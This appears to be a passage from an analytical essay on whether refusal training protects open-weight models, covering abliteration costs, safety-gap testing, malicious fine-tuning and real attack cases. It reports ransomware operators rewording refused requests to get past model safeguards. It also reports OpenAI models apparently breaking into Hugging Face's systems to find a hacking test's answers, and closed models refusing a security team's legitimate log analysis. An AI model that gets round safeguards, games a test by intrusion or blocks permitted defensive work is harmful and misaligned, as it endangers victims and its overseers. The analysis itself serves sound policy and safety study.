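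Restricting access has given defenders more time than refusals have. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. The defenders had less than five months before GLM-5.3 appeared. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn wrote in September 2026 that AI can now find and repair flaws faster than a person can, and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed.

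### One removal for every copy

The strongest reason to expect refusals to prevent less harm than an interlock is that people can copy a model once its refusals are removed. Suppose removing the approval step from a gun with no automatic mode costs $500 per gun. The table compares that with the roughly $4,400 Anthropic spent on its first abliteration of GLM-5.3.

| Guns or users | Total cost for guns | Cost per gun | Total cost for one shared model | Cost per user |
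|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $500 | $4,400 | $4,400 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $500 | $4,400 | $440 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 | $4,400 | $4.40 |
| 100,000 | $50 million | $500 | $4,400 | About 4 cents |

Removing the model's refusals costs more than removing the guns' interlocks until there are nine users. After that it costs less, and the difference keeps growing as users are added. Doubling the cost of removing the interlock would add $50 million to the cost of altering 100,000 guns, or $500 per gun, while doubling the cost of removing the refusals would add only 4 cents per user. Tamper resistance is therefore worth far more on a product whose holders must each remove the safeguard themselves.

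Copying also changes what a low removal rate means. Suppose 3,000 people are each able to remove a safeguard, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so. If the safeguard is an interlock and each person has one gun, the expected result is three altered guns, and the other 2,997 still need approval. If it is a model's refusal training, and anyone who strips the model also publishes it, the chance that at least one stripped copy becomes available to everybody is

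**1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%**

If a survey found that 99.9 per cent of holders left the safeguard in place, that would be excellent news about the guns but very little evidence about the safety of the model.

Users also have to pay to run the model, about $384 a day for a server that can run GLM-5.3, but they can share that cost too. Tech Against Terrorism's director warns that somebody could run a model stripped of its refusal training as an online service in a country with permissive laws. If 200 customers shared one server, each would pay $1.92 a day. But such a service would have an operator, a location and perhaps a customer list, so police would again have somebody to look for. A group that runs the model on its own server avoids this but has to pay the whole $384.

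### What known attackers used

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of real plots and attacks in which somebody used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals do not show whether any plotter used a stripped model, or how many of the deaths would have happened without AI.

The organisation's director nevertheless considers a model stripped of its refusal training close to ideal for terrorists, because it needs no account and no supplier can monitor its use or cut it off. Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, partly because terrorists have usually preferred cheap and simple tools. The director replies that a stripped model on a private computer is cheap and simple. That is true of small models, but the most capable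 ones need data-centre hardware.

In cybercrime, the best-documented attackers have used hosted models. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an operation that targeted an estimated 62 organisations. The security company SOCRadar found the attackers' records, containing 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, on an exposed server. The attackers used commercial models through an online service. When a model refused, the operator usually reworded the request to make it look legitimate. A person reviewed every step before the agent carried it out.

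Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports a similar case in which one hacker used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. It adds that open models speed up experts' work but cannot yet run whole campaigns for anyone who asks.

The evidence over-represents misuse of hosted models because suppliers record much of it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a political hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy, who each attacked multiple victims. Nobody can compile such a report on private copies. Suppose criminals run 100 campaigns with hosted models and 100 with private ones, and outsiders identify the model in 20 of the hosted campaigns and two of the private ones. The public record would then contain ten times as many campaigns with hosted models, although criminals used both equally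 often.

This bias affects the ransomware and lone hacker cases less, because investigators in both worked from the attackers' own files, which would probably have revealed any private stripped model. Two cases can't establish what most criminals do, but they suggest that rewording a request is often easier than obtaining and running a stripped model.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that the warnings about GLM-5.3 had been exaggerated. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He also wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, and that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

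Later that month, there were so many reports of serious flaws and break-ins that some experts called it "Black October". *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the wave to AI that finds flaws and helps hackers exploit them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but admits being nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

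Black October is weak evidence against open models in particular. Mowshowitz reports that the teams that found the PHP flaw used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attacks run by AI agents had crossed a significant threshold. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, describes attackers using teams of agents to speed up break-ins. It is now well established that hackers benefit from AI, but it is unclear how much they benefit from removing an open model's refusals.

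GLM-5.3 can clearly do harm. Vonk reports that in one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that read files from a visitor's computer. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with Firefox. Lambert replies that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack.

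Lambert's observation that no attack was publicly traced to GLM-5.3 in the month after its release is fairly good evidence against an immediate catastrophe but poor evidence against a slow rise in harm. If attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing no public case is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of public cases. Suppose criminals carry out one serious attack with the model every three months, and investigators publicly trace a quarter of attacks to it within the month. Then λ is 1/12, and the chance of seeing no public case is 92 per cent. With ten serious attacks a month and the same tracing rate, λ would be 2.5 and the chance would be only 8 per cent.

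### How a safeguard can mislead

A developer who tests a model with its refusals in place can easily misjudge whether to publish it, because the test only measures how the model behaves at release, and holders can remove the refusals afterwards.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much more dangerous help a model gives once its safeguards are removed. It scores the original model and a copy without safeguards by multiplying compliance by accuracy. The *safety gap* is the copy's score minus the original's.

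Two hypothetical models show how removing refusal training can reverse a safety ranking. Model A answers 80 per cent of dangerous questions correctly but complies with only 5 per cent of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives a risk score of 0.04. Model B is right 50 per cent of the time and complies with 40 per cent of requests, so it scores 0.20. On these scores, A looks five times safer. If a holder removes the refusal training from both, so that they comply with 99 per cent of requests, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.50. A developer who published A because it refused more often would have published the more dangerous model.

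The FAR.AI team measured the safety gap in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using questions about dangerous biology. Larger models answered more accurately, and the versions with their safeguards removed complied with most requests whatever their size, so the gap widened as the models grew. Comparing refusal rates alone would not have revealed this, because the increase came from the models' knowledge.

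The safety gap indicates how far a test of the original model would mislead somebody who relied on it, but it doesn't measure danger by itself. A knowledgeable model with no refusal training has a gap close to zero, because there is nothing to strip. The score of the stripped copy therefore matters more when deciding whether to publish weights. The FAR.AI toolkit also uses small sets of questions and only two ways of removing refusals, so a determined holder might get more out of a model than the toolkit measures.

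Whether a removable safeguard does more good than harm depends partly on whether it changes the decision to publish. Let H be the harm that a model would cause without refusals, and s the share of H that its refusals prevent. Let t be the chance that the developer publishes the model only because of the refusals. Otherwise the developer would publish it anyway. With probability 1 − t, the refusals prevent harm of sH. With probability t, they lead to a release that causes harm of (1 − s)H. The expected change in harm is

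**t(1 − s)H − (1 − t)sH = (t − s)H**

Refusals reduce expected harm only if the share of misuse they prevent is larger than the chance that they lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. If they prevent 30 per cent of misuse and that chance is 10 per cent, expected harm falls by 20 per cent of the harm the model would cause if released without them. If the chance is 50 per cent, expected harm rises by the same amount. This calculation leaves out the benefits of publishing the model, which could justify a release that causes some harm. It also assumes that the developer trusts the original test, which was run with the refusals in place. A developer who already knows that holders can remove the refusals has less reason to let them affect the decision.

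The Super aEgis II's approval mode may have had a similar effect. If it persuaded an army to buy a gun it would otherwise have rejected, the army now owns a gun that can also fire without approval. Approval that has become a formality can also reassure a defence ministry, because the ministry's records still show that a person approved every shot.

Tests of a hosted model can mislead too. Z.ai's screening and monitoring did not come with GLM-5.3's weights, so a good result for the hosted version would have been weak evidence that the weights were safe to publish.

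### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can avoid this mistake by attacking its own model before publishing it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, released with gpt-oss in August 2025, did this through *malicious fine-tuning*. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden text.

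The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk in both subjects under its own safety framework. Compared with existing open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This test is more demanding than only stripping the refusals because it trains the model for ability as well as compliance. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 purely by further training of GLM-5.2. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Vonk notes, GLM-5.2 never fully succeeded, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4 per cent of attempts. Somebody who had only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have missed what more training could add. Few holders have Z.ai's resources,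 but a published model stays available to those who do.

OpenAI's approach has several limits. The company judged its own product and wanted to release it. It tested only two subjects, so its results don't cover others, such as fraud. The weights will still be public in a few years, when attackers will have better methods and training material. Comparing each release with existing open models can also justify a long series of small increases in danger. If each of ten releases is 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before, the last is 63 per cent more dangerous than the model that preceded the series.

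In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism's director wrote that the organisation knew of no major open release whose developer had published an attempt to remove the model's own safeguards. OpenAI's study, published eleven months earlier, is at least a partial exception. It examined what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, which is the more important question for a release decision, while the organisation was asking for a test of how well the refusals resist removal. For Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3, outsiders published the removal costs after the weights were public.

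Judging a model by the harm it could do without its refusals would lead to different decisions than judging it by the cost of removing them. If the model could do little harm without refusals, a developer can publish it even though removal costs $200. If it could do great harm, a removal cost of $4,400 is no reason to publish, because the first person to pay it can share the result. Only a removal cost close to the cost of training a new model would change this, and no current method of protecting refusals brings it near that level.

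### Research and defence without refusals

Some people have good reasons to remove a safeguard. The FAR.AI researchers had to strip safeguards from models to measure the safety gap, and Arditi and colleagues discovered the refusal direction by altering open models. One AISI team's safety research depends on access to model weights. Without open models, only the companies that make models, and people with their permission, could do such work.

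Security teams also need answers that look dangerous. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the company's systems in July 2026, took passwords and access keys, and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. The security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The team first tried closed models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It finished the analysis in hours, when this would usually take days, and sent none of the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

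At the time, Hugging Face did not know whether the intruder was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which were looking for the answers to a hacking test. An open model with its refusal training removed would have been a plausible explanation, so the case also shows the risk of guessing which model was behind an attack.

Hugging Face doesn't say that it had removed GLM-5.2's refusals, although people sometimes cite this incident as an argument for removing refusals. The model's ordinary refusals apparently did not interfere, which fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests but not technical security work. The incident supports keeping a capable open model ready and shows that strict safeguards have drawbacks, but Hugging Face says that it is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

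A team that did need a stripped model would have to prepare one before an attack or download one that somebody else had stripped. Abliterating GLM-5.3 would take even a practised team about three days on an eight-GPU server, longer than the weekend in which the intruder moved through Hugging Face's servers.

Suppliers could instead give trusted defenders less restricted versions of closed models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That keeps the model out of most criminals' hands, but somebody has to choose who gets access. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Price also matters to these groups. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either of two closed models. At those prices, a volunteer who maintains a widely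 used program could afford to test it regularly, but an attacker could also afford to search it for vulnerabilities.
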